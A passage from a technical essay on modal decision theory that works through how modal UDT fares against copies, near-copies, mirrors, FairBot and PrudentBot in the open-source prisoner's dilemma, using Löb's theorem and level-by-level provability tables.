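2. Otherwise, if PA proves that the agent defects, it cooperates.
3. Otherwise, if PA proves for some numbers a and b that cooperating yields a and defecting yields b, and a is greater than b, it cooperates.
4. Otherwise, it defects.

Nisan's payoffs are one unit lower than those used here, so mutual cooperation yields 1 and mutual defection 0. Proposition 3 of the post states that both players cooperate if PA+1 is consistent.

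The proof starts with a lemma about the two chicken rules. If PA is inconsistent, it proves everything, including that the agent cooperates, so the agent defects by rule 1. If PA is consistent but PA+1 is not, PA proves its own inconsistency and therefore proves that the agent defects, so the agent cooperates by rule 2. If PA+1 is consistent, neither rule applies. These three cases correspond to level 0, level 1 and all higher levels. At levels 0 and 1, the agent makes the same moves as defect-first modal UDT. Commenters on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* similarly prove that when players share a formal system and inspect their actions in the same order, if one of them plays chicken, they all do.

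The lemma holds in both seats, so the players' moves match whenever a chicken rule applies. In the remaining case, PA+1 is consistent. If PA proves that the moves match, it also proves that cooperating yields 1 and defecting yields 0, so both players cooperate by rule 3. So in every case, if PA proves that the moves match, they do match. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that the moves match. This is essentially the argument given above for modal UDT, with the chicken rules handled separately.

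Slepnev commented that a properly defined agent shouldn't need Löb's theorem here, and guessed that Nisan had made the definition asymmetric by accident. The rules do treat the two actions differently, since the agent needs a reason to cooperate and defects without one. Nisan kept the definition and later posted a proof that doesn't use Löb's theorem.

The new proof again sets the chicken cases aside. Suppose PA+1 is consistent and the player in seat 0 cooperates. It must have done so by rule 3, so PA proves some pair of payoffs in which cooperating does better. Cooperating can yield only 1 or −1, and defecting only 2 or 0, so the pair must be 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. Any other such pair would include an impossible payoff for one of the actions, so by proving it PA would rule that action out, which the lemma excludes. A proof that the payoffs are 1 and 0 is also a proof that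 the other player's move matches seat 0's, whichever move seat 0 makes. The player in seat 1 can then derive the same pair of payoffs, so it cooperates too. The same argument works starting from seat 1, so the moves match in every case. PA proves this, and both players cooperate.

The rules favour one action, so the result might depend on which action is labelled "cooperate". Proposition 4 in Nisan's post swaps the labels, so that the action the agent calls "defect" now has the payoffs of cooperation. A good agent should now choose "defect". Nisan could not prove this at first and posted it as a conjecture. Swapping the labels in the earlier proof doesn't work, because a proof that "cooperate" is worse triggers no rule. The agent chooses "defect" only when there is no proof that "cooperate" is better, so proving the conjecture requires showing that no such proof exists.

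Under the new labels, "cooperate" yields 2 or 0 and "defect" yields 1 or −1. There are now three possible pairs in which "cooperate" does better:

- With 2 and 1, or with 0 and −1, PA would have proved the other player's move outright, which the lemma excludes.
- With 2 and −1, PA would have proved that the players always make opposite moves. The other player could then derive the same pair for itself, and both would choose "cooperate".

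So if one player chooses "cooperate" by rule 3, the other does too, and the moves again match in every case. PA proves that they match, and therefore that "cooperate" yields 0 and "defect" yields 1. A proof that either action yields any other payoff would rule that action out. Rule 3 therefore never applies, and both players choose "defect" and receive 1 each, the payoff for mutual cooperation.

The two traces above cover this case for modal UDT. Swapping the action names turns the cooperate-first version into the defect-first version, and both versions cooperate with their exact copies.

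## How different can the other program be before cooperation fails?

Modal UDT cooperates with a program that is not an exact copy as long as PA can prove that the two players make the same move, even if the opponent's code looks nothing like the agent's. Without that proof, a change as small as swapping the order of two tests can make cooperation fail. Cooperation can fail even when the opponent always makes the same move as the agent.

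### Differences that do no harm

Suppose a programmer translates the agent into another language, renames its variables and deletes the three tests that never affect its move. CliqueBot would defect against the new program, but Modal UDT cooperates with it because the program still satisfies the same equation and PA can prove that it does. The fixed-point theorem then implies that the two programs' moves are provably equivalent, whatever their language or Gödel numbering. Barasz and colleagues conclude that the moves of two modal agents against each other depend only on their formulas.

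Barasz and colleagues call two programs behaviourally equivalent if PA proves that they make the same move against every opponent, and they show that no modal agent treats two such programs differently. For cooperation, PA only has to prove that the players' moves match in the game they are playing. For example, changing a cooperate-first agent's default from "cooperate" to "defect" produces a program that is not behaviourally equivalent to the original, since some opponents drive the agent to its default. But when the original plays the altered version, both cooperate at level 0, defect at level 1 and cooperate from level 2 onwards, as two copies do. Neither reaches its default, so PA proves that their moves match, and each scores 2. This illustrates Demski's observation, in the comments on cousin_it's post, that the agent needs no separate way of recognising its copies.

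Much of the search order doesn't affect the agent's move either. Each round after the first contains one of the three tests that never affect the move, so swapping the two tests in such a round makes no difference against any opponent. The cooperate-first and defect-first versions effectively differ only in the order of □¬A and □(A ∨ B) in the first round and in the default.

### The same tests in a different order

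In this example, the agent is the cooperate-first version and the opponent is the defect-first version. For each level, the table shows the first test that passes for each player and the resulting move.

| Level | Agent's test | Agent | Opponent's test | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | □¬A | cooperates | □(A ∨ B) | defects |
| 1 | □(A ∨ B) | defects | □(A ∨ B) | defects |
| 2 | □(B → A) | defects | □¬B | cooperates |
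| 3 | □(A → ¬B) | cooperates | □(A → ¬B) | cooperates |
| 4 | none | cooperates by default | none | defects by default |

At level 0 every test passes, so each player acts on its first test, and the agent cooperates while the opponent defects. This rules out a proof of A → B, the statement that would justify cooperating. At level 1, A ∨ B has held so far, and both players defect because defection appears to give a payoff of 3. At level 2 it no longer does, since both players defected at level 1. The agent now defects because B → A has held at both earlier levels, so defection appears to lead to mutual defection. The opponent has defected at both levels, so its chicken rule makes it cooperate. At level 3 both players cooperate because cooperation appears to lead to the worst outcome.

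By level 4, all four combinations of moves have occurred. Each tested sentence is false for at least one combination, so from level 4 onwards every box is false and both players use their defaults. With the usual default, the first action on the list, the agent cooperates and the opponent defects. The agent gets 0 and the opponent gets 3, although each would have scored 2 against its own copy.

The outcome of this match depends only on the players' default actions. Each scores 1 if both default to defection and 2 if both default to cooperation, but in the second case they would have cooperated even if neither could read the other's code.

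Neither □¬A nor □(A ∨ B) is true in this match, so both tests fail. Their order still matters because PA cannot prove that they fail. PA cannot rule out its own inconsistency, and if it were inconsistent, both tests would pass and the order would decide the move. Benson-Tilsen's results on search order concern a universe in which the payoff depends only on the agent's action. There, if the agent starts each search at the highest possible payoff, the order of the actions matters only for breaking ties. When the opponent also reasons about the agent, that order can make the agent lose the game.

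Slepnev's 2011 program has the same weakness. Its first step is to take any action that PA proves it will not take, but its description doesn't specify which action it checks first. Suppose the first player checks defection first and the second checks cooperation first. If PA were inconsistent, the first player would defect and the second would cooperate, with payoffs of 3 and 0 respectively. Anything PA proves must also hold in that case, so the only payoff PA could prove for the first player's defection is 3, and the only one for the second player's cooperation is 0.

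Each player moves only if it finds a payoff for both actions. The second player would then find 0 for cooperating and more than 0 for defecting, so it never cooperates. The first player would find 3 for defecting, the highest payoff in the game, and would defect. Since PA proves only truths, it would get 3, which requires the second player to cooperate. The second player never does, so the first player never finds both payoffs and stops without choosing. The second player then stops too, because if it had found both payoffs, it would have defected and received a payoff, which is impossible when its opponent makes no move. Two programs that check the actions in the same order avoid this problem, because they would make the same move even if PA were inconsistent.

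The program's first step could instead be to read through PA's theorems and respond to the first one that excludes an action, but then the order of the theorems creates the same difficulty. Two such programs can cooperate if PA proves that both orderings would lead to the same action. Otherwise, the argument above still applies.

Slepnev claimed cooperation only for the symmetric game, and an agent that defects by default can reasonably be defended for not cooperating here. If the other program is a modified version of the agent, and the agent cannot prove that the modification is harmless, cooperating risks a payoff of 0. This defence does not cover the cooperate-first agent in the table, which cooperates without having proved anything about its opponent and gets 0.

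### The same tests in different proof systems

In the next case, both players are cooperate-first, but the agent searches for proofs in PA and the opponent searches in PA+1. □₁X means "PA+1 proves X", so its truth doesn't depend on whether X holds at level 0.

| Level | Agent's test | Agent | Opponent's test | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | □¬A | cooperates | □₁¬B | cooperates |
| 1 | □(A ∨ B) | defects | □₁¬B | cooperates |
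| 2 | □(A ∨ B) | defects | □₁(A ∨ B) | defects |
| 3 | □(A → B) | cooperates | □₁(A → B) | defects |
| 4 | none | default | □₁(B → ¬A) | cooperates |

Both players cooperate at level 0. At level 1 the opponent's boxes still have no levels to check, so they are all true and it cooperates again. From then on the opponent runs one step behind the agent. By level 4 all four combinations of moves have occurred, so all of the agent's tests fail. The opponent's tests ignore level 0, the only level so far at which both players cooperated, so the sentence B → ¬A, "if the opponent cooperates, the agent defects", still passes for the opponent.

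If the agent defaults to defection, it defects at level 4 while the opponent cooperates. This agrees with B → ¬A, so the opponent's test keeps passing and the moves never change. The agent gets 3 and the opponent 0. The opponent correctly proves that cooperating leads to the worst outcome, and it cooperates because this is the only consequence it can prove about either of its actions. Without the test for the worst outcome, it would play its default move instead.

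If the agent defaults to cooperation, as is usual for this version, both players cooperate at level 4. That makes □₁(B → ¬A) false at level 5, and the opponent uses its default from then on. If the opponent also defaults to cooperation, each player scores 2, but if it defaults to defection, it exploits the agent. Two defect-first agents with these proof systems do worse than two copies. Levels 0 to 4 give DD, CD, DD, DC and CC, where C is cooperate, D is defect and the agent's move is listed first. Every test then fails, so both players defect by default and each scores 1.

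By contrast, Barasz and colleagues note that two FairBots cooperate even if they use different formal systems, as long as everything provable in some common system is provable in both, and the common system is strong enough to carry out the Löbian argument. The two systems may even contradict each other. For example, a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent cooperates with one that searches in PA+1.

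At level 0 both FairBots cooperate, since all boxes are true there. Each then cooperates at every later level because the other has cooperated at all the levels before it. Changing the proof system only changes which levels a FairBot ignores, and this makes no difference because both cooperate at those levels. Modal UDT does not settle on an action immediately. Even against an exact copy, the cooperate-first version cooperates, defects and then cooperates again. Two copies make these changes at the same levels, but two agents with different proof systems make them at different levels, so their actions no longer always match. In this respect, modal UDT tolerates more difference in the other program than CliqueBot does, but much less than FairBot.

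### A mirror that is accurate but not provably accurate

The next opponent first uses the oracle to check whether PA proves 0 = 1. If PA does, the opponent defects. Otherwise it runs the agent and copies its move, so B ↔ A ∧ ¬□⊥. Since PA is consistent, this opponent always makes the same move as the agent, unlike the opponents in the previous two examples. The agent would therefore earn 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

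PA+1 proves that the mirror always makes the same move as the agent, but PA does not, because it cannot prove its own consistency. The table shows two matches between the cooperate-first agent and the mirror, one where the agent uses PA and one where it uses PA+1.

| Level | Agent using PA | Mirror | Agent using PA+1 | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cooperates | defects | cooperates | defects |
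| 1 | defects | defects | cooperates | cooperates |
| 2 | defects | defects | defects | defects |
| 3 | defects | defects | cooperates | cooperates |
| 4 | defects | defects | cooperates | cooperates |

The agent using PA cooperates at level 0 while the mirror defects, so it never has a proof that cooperation leads to mutual cooperation. At level 1 it defects because A ∨ B held at level 0. From level 2 onwards it passes the test □(B → A), because the mirror cooperates only if the agent does. Passing amounts to a proof that defection leads to mutual defection, so the agent defects and scores 1 when it could have scored 2.

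The agent using PA+1 ignores level 0. From level 1 onwards the mirror matches it, so the game proceeds as it would against an exact copy, but one level later. The agent cooperates and scores 2.

True equivalence is therefore not enough for cooperation. The agent that uses PA defects even though its opponent's move will always equal its own. It has a proof about the payoff of defecting but none about cooperating, so it takes the action it can evaluate, despite the poor payoff. Neither the chicken rule nor a spurious proof causes this mistake.

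The defect-first version does cooperate with this mirror. Both defect at level 0, so PA proves that their moves match in this game, and both cooperate. But the defect-first version fails against a mirror that checks the consistency of PA+1 before copying, because that mirror defects at levels 0 and 1, while the defect-first agent cooperates at level 1. Moving the agent to a stronger fixed theory doesn't solve the problem either. If a cooperate-first agent uses PA+n, a mirror that first checks the consistency of PA+n defects at every level from 0 to n. The agent cooperates at level n, gets no proof of mutual cooperation and ends up defecting.

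### When a stronger proof system is enough

PA+1 solves the first mirror, PA+2 solves the second, and each of the others is solved by some system in the series. Fallenstein proved a general theorem of this kind for extensional problems, in which the outcome depends only on the action taken and not on what PA can prove about the agent. A problem is provably extensional if PA proves that any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. Every problem that mentions the agent's action only outside boxes qualifies, including the mirror, whose definition contains a box but doesn't put the agent's action inside it.

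The theorem states that for every provably extensional problem, there is a true axiom that makes modal UDT do as well as any agent can, if the agent searches for proofs in PA with this axiom added. The proof has four steps:

1. In an extensional problem, each action has one true outcome. Pick an action whose outcome is the best of these.
2. Add a true axiom to PA from which it follows that an agent that always takes this action gets this outcome. Since the problem is provably extensional, the new system also proves "if modal UDT takes this action, it gets this outcome".
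3. Modal UDT's search therefore stops at this implication at the latest. The search goes from the best outcome down, so if it stops earlier, it stops at an outcome that is at least as good.
4. The axioms of the system are all true, so the implication that stopped the search is true as well, and the agent gets the outcome it was looking for.

An earlier, informal version of the first part of this argument appears in cousin_it's post. According to the post, a fair problem is one in which every action provably leads to some outcome, and the agent obviously chooses correctly in such problems. Cooperating with the mirror leads to mutual cooperation, but PA cannot prove this. Fallenstein's theorem adds a guarantee that it becomes provable when some true axiom is added to PA.

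The original theorem uses an axiom designed for the problem at hand. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* compares modal UDT with any rival also defined by provability. Modal UDT does at least as well as the rival if modal UDT's proof system can prove which action the rival takes and what outcome it gets. The proof is the same as before, with the rival's action in place of the best one.

A comment on that post credits Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff with a further simplification, which replaces the specially designed axiom with a strong enough consistency axiom. This works because each statement about what an action leads to is built only from boxes and connectives. In the level-by-level method, the statement's column therefore settles at some level n, and PA+n proves either the statement or its negation. So for any provably extensional problem, some PA+n is strong enough, and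 all stronger systems in the series work too. The comment calls the settling result an unpublished folk theorem, but a later note in the thread points out that the logician George Boolos had already proved it.

### Why a stronger system does not rescue near-copies

A modal UDT opponent is not an extensional problem, even if it is an exact copy of the agent, because the payoff depends on more than the agent's move. Both versions of modal UDT defect against CooperateBot and cooperate with their own copies, so CooperateBot gets 0 and a copy gets 2, although both cooperate. The opponent's move depends on what PA can prove, and PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates but not that the copy does.

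If the opponent is provably equivalent to the agent, as an exact copy is, the agent's equation is the same as if the opponent made the agent's move by definition. That simpler problem is extensional, and modal UDT solves it without any extra axiom. This holds only for the agent and its provable equivalents. When any other program plays against the copy, the copy's move need not match that program's move.

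A near-copy allows no such replacement. The agent's move appears only inside boxes in the defect-first opponent's equation, and no proof links that move to the opponent's, so the theorem does not apply. Adding consistency axioms changes little. If both players in the search-order match use PA+n instead of PA, they ignore the levels below n, so all their boxes are true up to and including level n. The first row of the table therefore repeats through level n, and the other rows follow in the same order. The agent still ends up with 0.

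Strengthening only one player's system by a single step doesn't help either. If the agent uses PA+1, levels 0 to 4 give CD, CD, DD, DC and CC. If the opponent uses it instead, they give CD, DD, DC, CD and CC. In both matches, all four combinations occur at levels that both players take into account, so every test fails and each player takes its default action.

*PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* describes a more ambitious repair. When the ordinary agent reaches a later test, the oracle has already shown that the earlier tests failed, but the proofs the agent looks for cannot use this fact. The "escalating" version moves to the next stronger proof system after each failed test. Its later proofs can assume that the earlier systems are consistent, and so can show that the earlier searches found nothing.

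Running each successive test in a stronger system does not repair the search-order match, although it seems to address the cause of the trouble, which is that PA cannot prove that the first tests fail. All eight tests are restored here, because tests that were redundant in a single system can now make a difference. If each player runs its first test in PA, its second in PA+1 and so on up to PA+7, levels 0 to 9 give CD, DD, CC, CD, DC, CD, DC, CD, CC and DD, and no test passes from level 10 onwards. The agent then cooperates by default and the opponent defects by default, so the payoffs are again 0 and 3. Each stronger system adds a new level at which its test has nothing to check and passes automatically. If no earlier test passes at that level, the player acts on that test, and the two players run different tests at the same position in their lists.

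Escalation has other limits. The post constructs a problem in which the predictor cannot predict the agent's move, even though it uses a stronger system than any the agent uses. In another problem, the predictor does predict the move, and the escalating agent does worse than a program that always takes the same action.

The agent therefore has trouble with near-copies for a different reason than with the mirror. The mirror's move depends on the agent's move and on one fact about PA, so an agent that can prove this fact can work out what each action leads to. With a near-copy, each program's move depends on what can be proved about the other, so strengthening the agent's proof system also changes what the near-copy responds to. No general guarantee is possible for problems of this kind, because for some pairs of them no modal agent does as well as possible in both.

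### "Evil" problems

The theorem has a limit even for extensional problems, because it lets one choose the proof system after seeing the problem. If the agent is fixed first, one can design a problem to defeat that agent. Such problems are called "evil".

Suppose an agent chooses between left and right, and its payoff depends on a calculation of what modal UDT, using PA and testing left first, would choose in this same problem. The agent gets 0 for making the calculated choice and 1 for making the other. The problem is extensional, since the calculated choice is fixed and the payoff depends only on whether the agent's actual choice differs from it. Modal UDT always makes the calculated choice and gets 0, while a program that makes the opposite choice without any reasoning gets 1.

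Let L stand for "modal UDT goes left". PA proves that the agent's choice matches the calculated one, and therefore that the agent gets 0. Going left would imply a payoff of 1 only if the agent doesn't go left, so the test for whether going left provably yields 1 becomes □¬L. The corresponding test for going right becomes □L. If both tests fail, the agent finds that going left provably yields 0, and goes left. Its equation is L ↔ □¬L ∨ ¬□L, the same as for the cooperate-first agent against an exact copy, so L is true, and modal UDT goes left and gets 0.

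PA+2 proves that the weaker agent goes left. A version of modal UDT that uses PA+2 can therefore prove that going right yields 1, so it goes right, as the theorem implies. This version has its own evil problem, built around its choice, which a still stronger version can solve. The weaker agent does not necessarily reason badly when it loses in this way. The problem depends on one question that its proof system is slightly too weak to answer, and an agent with the answer added as an axiom would win. But no single version of modal UDT does as well as possible in every extensional problem, and the same construction works against any other decision procedure defined by provability.

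## Does it cooperate with FairBot or PrudentBot?

Modal UDT does not reach mutual cooperation with FairBot or PrudentBot. Both programs cooperate only if PA proves that their opponent cooperates, and PA never proves this about modal UDT, so both defect. Modal UDT, with its usual default, cooperates anyway and scores 0.

### FairBot and the Löbian proof

FairBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. In a post announcing the paper by Barasz and colleagues, LaVictoire traces FairBot to a 2010 post by Slepnev. No program can exploit FairBot as long as PA proves only truths, because FairBot cooperates only when PA proves that the opponent does too.

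Two FairBots that search only through proofs up to a fixed length cooperate with each other, even though each one's move seems to depend on the other's. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, describe presenting this match to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty. After five minutes of discussion, around 95% guessed that the search would run out and the programs would defect.

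Suppose that two programmers have written their FairBots independently, so that the players satisfy A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A but need not share any code. The proof that they cooperate has four steps:

1. If PA proves A and PA proves B, each program finds the proof it is looking for, so both cooperate: (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B).
2. A proof of A ∧ B contains a proof of each part: □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
3. Together these give □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), which PA proves from the definitions of the two programs.
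4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B.

Barasz and colleagues also give a shorter proof for a FairBot playing itself, but they prefer this one because it doesn't assume that the two moves are the same. PA proves what the moves are here, while in a match between two copies of modal UDT it proves only that the moves match.

The same argument doesn't work for mutual defection. FairBot defects when it finds no proof of cooperation, and a proof that both players defect doesn't rule out a proof that they cooperate, since an inconsistent system would prove both. The argument does work for a program that Critch and colleagues study, which cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects. Two copies of this program with a large enough proof limit defect against each other, even though it looks more generous than FairBot.

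### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and scores 2 where it could have scored 3. PrudentBot corrects this by adding a second condition. It cooperates if both of these hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

It wasn't obvious that any program of this kind could defect against CooperateBot and still cooperate with FairBot. LaVictoire's earlier candidate, Masquerade, cooperated with some complicated variants of FairBot but not with the original. According to LaVictoire, the group found nothing better until after Barasz and Herreshoff wrote software to compute the outcome of a match.

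| Opponent | Does PA prove it cooperates with PrudentBot? | Does PA+1 prove it defects against DefectBot? | PrudentBot's score | Opponent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Yes | No | 3 | 0 |
| DefectBot | No | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | Yes | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | Yes | Yes | 2 | 2 |

FairBot cooperates with DefectBot only if PA proves that DefectBot cooperates, which would make PA inconsistent. PA+1 proves that PA is consistent, so it proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot. PA proves that PA+1 proves this, so PrudentBot's second condition always holds against FairBot, and its equation reduces to FairBot's. The Löbian proof then applies as before. PrudentBot also cooperates with DefectBot only if PA is inconsistent, so two PrudentBots cooperate for the same reason.

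The second search must use a stronger system than the first. PA alone doesn't prove that FairBot or PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, because at level 0 they cooperate with it. A PrudentBot that ran both searches in PA would therefore defect against itself and against FairBot. PrudentBot's safety comes entirely from the first condition, so a system stronger than PA+1 would let it cooperate with more opponents at no extra risk, as Barasz and colleagues point out.

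### The matches with modal UDT

FairBot and PrudentBot both defect, so we only need to work out modal UDT's move. Against FairBot, B ↔ □A, and the cooperate-first version plays as follows.

| Level | Agent's test | Agent | FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | □¬A | cooperates | cooperates |
| 1 | □(A ∨ B) | defects | cooperates |
| 2 | □(A ∨ B) | defects | defects |
| 3 | □(A → B) | cooperates | defects |
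| 4 | none | cooperates by default | defects |

At level 1 FairBot appears to cooperate whatever the agent does, so the agent defects to get 3. FairBot then defects from level 2 onwards, because a box that has turned false stays false. At level 3 the agent tries for mutual cooperation, since FairBot has so far cooperated whenever the agent did, but FairBot still defects. By level 4 all four combinations of moves have occurred, so every test fails and the agent uses its default. If the default is cooperation, as usual, the agent gets 0 and FairBot gets 3. If the default is defection, each gets 1.

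The defect-first version ends up in the same position without reaching its default.

| Level | Agent's test | Agent | FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | □(A ∨ B) | defects | cooperates |
| 1 | □(A ∨ B) | defects | defects |
| 2 | □¬A | cooperates | defects |
| 3 | □(A → ¬B) | cooperates | defects |

All later rows repeat row 3. The two players never cooperate at the same level, so PA proves that cooperating gives the agent the worst outcome, a payoff of 0. PA proves no exact outcome for defecting, because FairBot cooperated at level 0 and defected at level 1. The agent therefore cooperates and takes the certain 0, although defecting would have given it at least 1. Changing the default can't help this version of the agent.

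PrudentBot makes the same moves as FairBot at every level of both tables. PA+1 proves that the cooperate-first agent defects against DefectBot, so PrudentBot's second condition always holds for that agent and only the first matters. Proving the same thing about the defect-first agent takes PA+2, so the second condition fails from level 2 onwards. By then the first condition has already failed, so PrudentBot would defect anyway.

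CooperateBot does no reasoning and gets 2 from FairBot. This doesn't contradict Fallenstein's optimality theorem, which covers only problems where the payoff depends on the agent's action alone. Against FairBot, the payoff also depends on what PA can prove about that action.

### Why FairBot looks like CooperateBot

Modal UDT's failure with FairBot is an instance of a more general result about modal agents of rank 0, whose formulas refer only to the moves in the current match and not to how the opponent would treat a third program. Barasz and colleagues show that if PA proves that such an agent cooperates with FairBot, PA also proves that it cooperates with CooperateBot.

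Since FairBot cooperates exactly when PA proves that the agent does, the theorem applies whenever FairBot cooperates. Let A be the agent's move and φ(B) its formula, where the only variable, B, is the opponent's move. Against CooperateBot, B is always true (⊤), so the agent's move is φ(⊤). Against FairBot, B is □A, so the agent's move is φ(□A).

Suppose PA proves A. A proof in PA can be verified within PA, so PA also proves □A, the sentence "FairBot cooperates". PA therefore proves that □A and ⊤ are equivalent, so either can replace the other in the agent's formula. This makes φ(□A) and φ(⊤) provably equivalent, so the agent provably makes the same move against FairBot as against an opponent that always cooperates.

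Modal UDT's equation also mentions its own move, but it is equivalent to a formula that doesn't, so modal UDT has rank 0. It defects against CooperateBot, so it cannot get FairBot's cooperation. The theorem also applies to versions with another test order, default or proof system. An agent that looks only at the current match has to choose between taking 3 from CooperateBot and getting 2 from FairBot.

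PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and defects against CooperateBot by checking how its opponent plays against DefectBot. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, while FairBot defects. DefectBot stands in for PrudentBot's own defection, so PrudentBot is roughly checking what the opponent would do if PrudentBot defected. For the same purpose, modal UDT searches for a proof of "if the agent defects, the opponent cooperates". But this sentence follows from any proof that the opponent cooperates, even if the opponent cooperates only because the agent does.

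PrudentBot checks whether its opponent defects against DefectBot, but this check can miss an opponent it could exploit. A program could recognise DefectBot's source code, defect against it, and cooperate with everyone else. PrudentBot would cooperate with this program and score 2, although it could have defected and scored 3.

### An agent with only one test

Consider an agent that runs just one of modal UDT's tests. It cooperates if PA proves "if the agent cooperates, the opponent cooperates", and otherwise defects, so A ↔ □(A → B). This condition looks easier to meet than FairBot's, since A → B is a weaker statement than B. The two turn out to be equivalent:

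- Suppose the agent cooperates. Then PA proves A → B. PA can check that this proof exists, so it also proves that the agent cooperates, which is A. From A and A → B it derives B.
- Suppose PA proves B. Then it also proves A → B, so the agent cooperates.

The agent therefore satisfies A ↔ □B, which is FairBot's equation. PA can carry out this argument for any opponent, so the one-test agent is provably equivalent to FairBot. It cooperates with itself, FairBot and PrudentBot.

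Critch and colleagues study a version with a limit on proof length, which they call CIMCIC and which no opponent can exploit. The Löbian argument works here too, so for large enough limits CIMCIC cooperates with itself and with the length-limited FairBot. This holds even though, as they note, two CIMCICs might seem stuck because each is ready to cooperate only if its cooperation implies the other's.

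Modal UDT contains this same test, so the tests before it must cause the problem. In the cooperate-first version, deleting □(A ∨ B), which looks for a proof that defection yields 3, is enough to change the result. At level 0 the agent and FairBot both cooperate. From level 1 onwards the first remaining test, □¬A, fails, but □(A → B) passes because both players have cooperated at every lower level. Both therefore cooperate at every level and score 2 each, and the same happens against PrudentBot. In the defect-first version, □A would also have to be deleted, because it is no longer redundant without □(A ∨ B).

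As the theorem requires, the altered agent cooperates with CooperateBot. The deleted test therefore gains the original agent one point against CooperateBot but, with cooperation as the default, loses it two points against each of FairBot and PrudentBot. Whether the test helps overall depends on which opponents the agent is likely to meet. LaVictoire argues that CooperateBot matters because the world isn't divided into agents and other things, and any natural phenomenon that doesn't predict the agent's behaviour is in effect a CooperateBot or a DefectBot.

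An agent can fail to reach mutual cooperation with FairBot even if it doesn't test whether it can exploit its opponent. The chicken rule in Slepnev's 2011 program is enough to cause this, because it stops the program from being provably cooperative, and FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will.

### Two problems that no modal agent can both win

Predictors that work like FairBot cause difficulties even when there is no opponent to exploit. LaVictoire, working with Herreshoff, devised two problems in which an agent goes left or right and gets either a good or a bad outcome. In one problem the outcome is good if and only if PA proves that the agent goes left, and in the other, if and only if PA proves that the agent goes right.

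Each problem is trivial on its own, since a program that always goes the rewarded way wins. But no modal decision theory wins both. A modal decision theory is a fixed formula that chooses an action based on what is provable about actions and outcomes. At level 0 every boxed formula is true, whatever the problem, so the theory chooses the same action in both problems. If this action is left, PA cannot prove that the agent goes right in the second problem, so the agent gets the bad outcome there. If it is right, the same happens in the first problem, because PA cannot prove that the agent goes left.

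A version of modal UDT that tests left first wins the problem that rewards going left. It goes left at every level, so PA proves that it does. In the problem meant to reward going right, it goes left at levels 0 and 1, then right from level 2 onwards. It ends up going right, but PA cannot prove this, so the outcome is bad.

### Does a stronger predictor help?

PA+2 does prove that the agent goes right in that last example, so one might try a stronger predictor. In a comment on *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT*, a reader points out that LaVictoire's proof no longer works if the predictors use PA+100. The reader suggests that an agent could then win both problems by taking one action if its proof search succeeds and the other if it fails. The reader also conjectures that with N actions and a predictor that uses PA+M, some agent can win all N problems exactly when M is at least N − 1.

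This doesn't work for modal agents. A predictor that uses PA+100 ignores levels 0 to 99, so it has nothing to check until level 101. At levels 0 to 100, the outcome is therefore good in both problems, whatever the agent does. The agent's formula can't distinguish the problems at these levels, so the agent takes the same action in both at level 100, which is the first level the predictor checks. If the agent goes left there, PA+100 cannot prove that it goes right, and vice versa, so the agent loses one of the problems. The same argument applies to PA+M for every M. A program that read the text of the problem could win both, but it could also do that against the original predictors.

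Strengthening FairBot in this way doesn't help it cooperate with modal UDT either. Suppose a FairBot that uses PA+n found a proof that modal UDT cooperates. PA could check this proof, so it would prove that FairBot cooperates. The test □(A ∨ B) would then succeed, so modal UDT would defect and FairBot would have proved something false.

*PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* refutes both parts of a conjecture by LaVictoire about the escalating agent, which moves to a stronger system after each failed test. The conjecture was that a predictor with a stronger system than any the agent uses would always predict the agent correctly, and that the agent would take the best action given a correct prediction. The post uses two small problems in which the agent chooses between a safe action that yields 5 and a risky action whose payoff depends on the predictor.

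| | Risky action if PA+100 proves that the agent plays safe | Risky action otherwise | Safe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First problem** | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| **Second problem** | 0 | 10 | 5 |

In the first problem, the agent plays safe, but PA+100 cannot prove this. At levels 0 to 100 the predictor again has nothing to check, so "PA+100 proves that the agent plays safe" is true and the risky action yields 10. The agent takes the risky action up to level 101 and plays safe only from level 102. PA+102 can prove that the agent plays safe, but if the predictor used PA+102, the agent would take the risky action for two more levels, and the predictor would again be too weak to prove that it plays safe.

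In the second problem, the predictor is right. The agent plays safe from level 3 onwards, and PA+100 proves that it does. But the agent gets 5, while a program that always takes the risky action gets 10. To choose the risky action, the agent would need a proof that it yields 10. This requires a proof that PA+100 won't wrongly predict the safe action, which PA cannot give because it cannot prove that PA+100 is consistent. Making the predictor stronger makes it harder for the agent to verify that the predictor is reliable.

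The post ends by suggesting a much stronger predictor, one that uses PA plus all true Π₁ sentences. A Π₁ sentence states that no number has a certain property, where a program can check any given number for that property. An example is "No number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA." No program can list all the true Π₁ sentences, so such a predictor needs a more powerful oracle than the one the agents use.

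A FairBot with this system does cooperate with modal UDT. Modal UDT's move depends only on whether PA proves certain sentences. If PA proves one of them, FairBot's system can verify the proof. If it doesn't, "PA does not prove this sentence" is a true Π₁ sentence and so is one of FairBot's axioms. FairBot's system can therefore always prove what modal UDT does, and since all its axioms are true, FairBot cooperates exactly when modal UDT does.

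PA can formalize enough of this reasoning to prove A → B ("if the agent cooperates, FairBot cooperates"), so modal UDT passes its test for mutual cooperation. It passes neither of the earlier tests. PA cannot prove ¬A, that modal UDT defects, because the cooperate-first version would then cooperate straight away, and the defect-first version would cooperate unless PA also proved A ∨ B. PA cannot prove A ∨ B either, because modal UDT would then defect, FairBot would defect too, and A ∨ B would be false. Both versions therefore cooperate, and each player scores 2.

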